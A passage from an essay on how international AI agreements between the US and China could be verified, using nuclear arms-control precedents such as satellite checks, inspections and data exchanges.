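Even an agreement with inspectors would need the 1972 clauses. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that could hide a forbidden cluster, and one of them does. If inspectors visited 20 at random each year, the most the draft allows, they would have a 2 percent chance each year of visiting the right one. They would need information from satellites and informants to choose where to go, and a ban on concealment would protect part of that information.

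Some measures fall between the two positions, as opening the roofs of missile garages did under the INF Treaty. An AI agreement could let one side ask the other to switch off a data center for a day and use infrared satellites to check that it cooled. This would show that the owner had turned it off, but not what the data center had been used for before.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to their full treaty. The United States and China would first make joint declarations, and later tell each other in confidence the locations and capacity of their data centers. They would also give notice of large training runs. Satellites could check the locations, much as receivers could check the telemetry tapes exchanged under START. The two countries would wait until after these steps to negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify them.

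Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, likewise expect that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. The nuclear powers could take 15 years to move from satellite verification in 1972 to inspections under the INF Treaty because silos were as easy to see at the end of that time as at the beginning.
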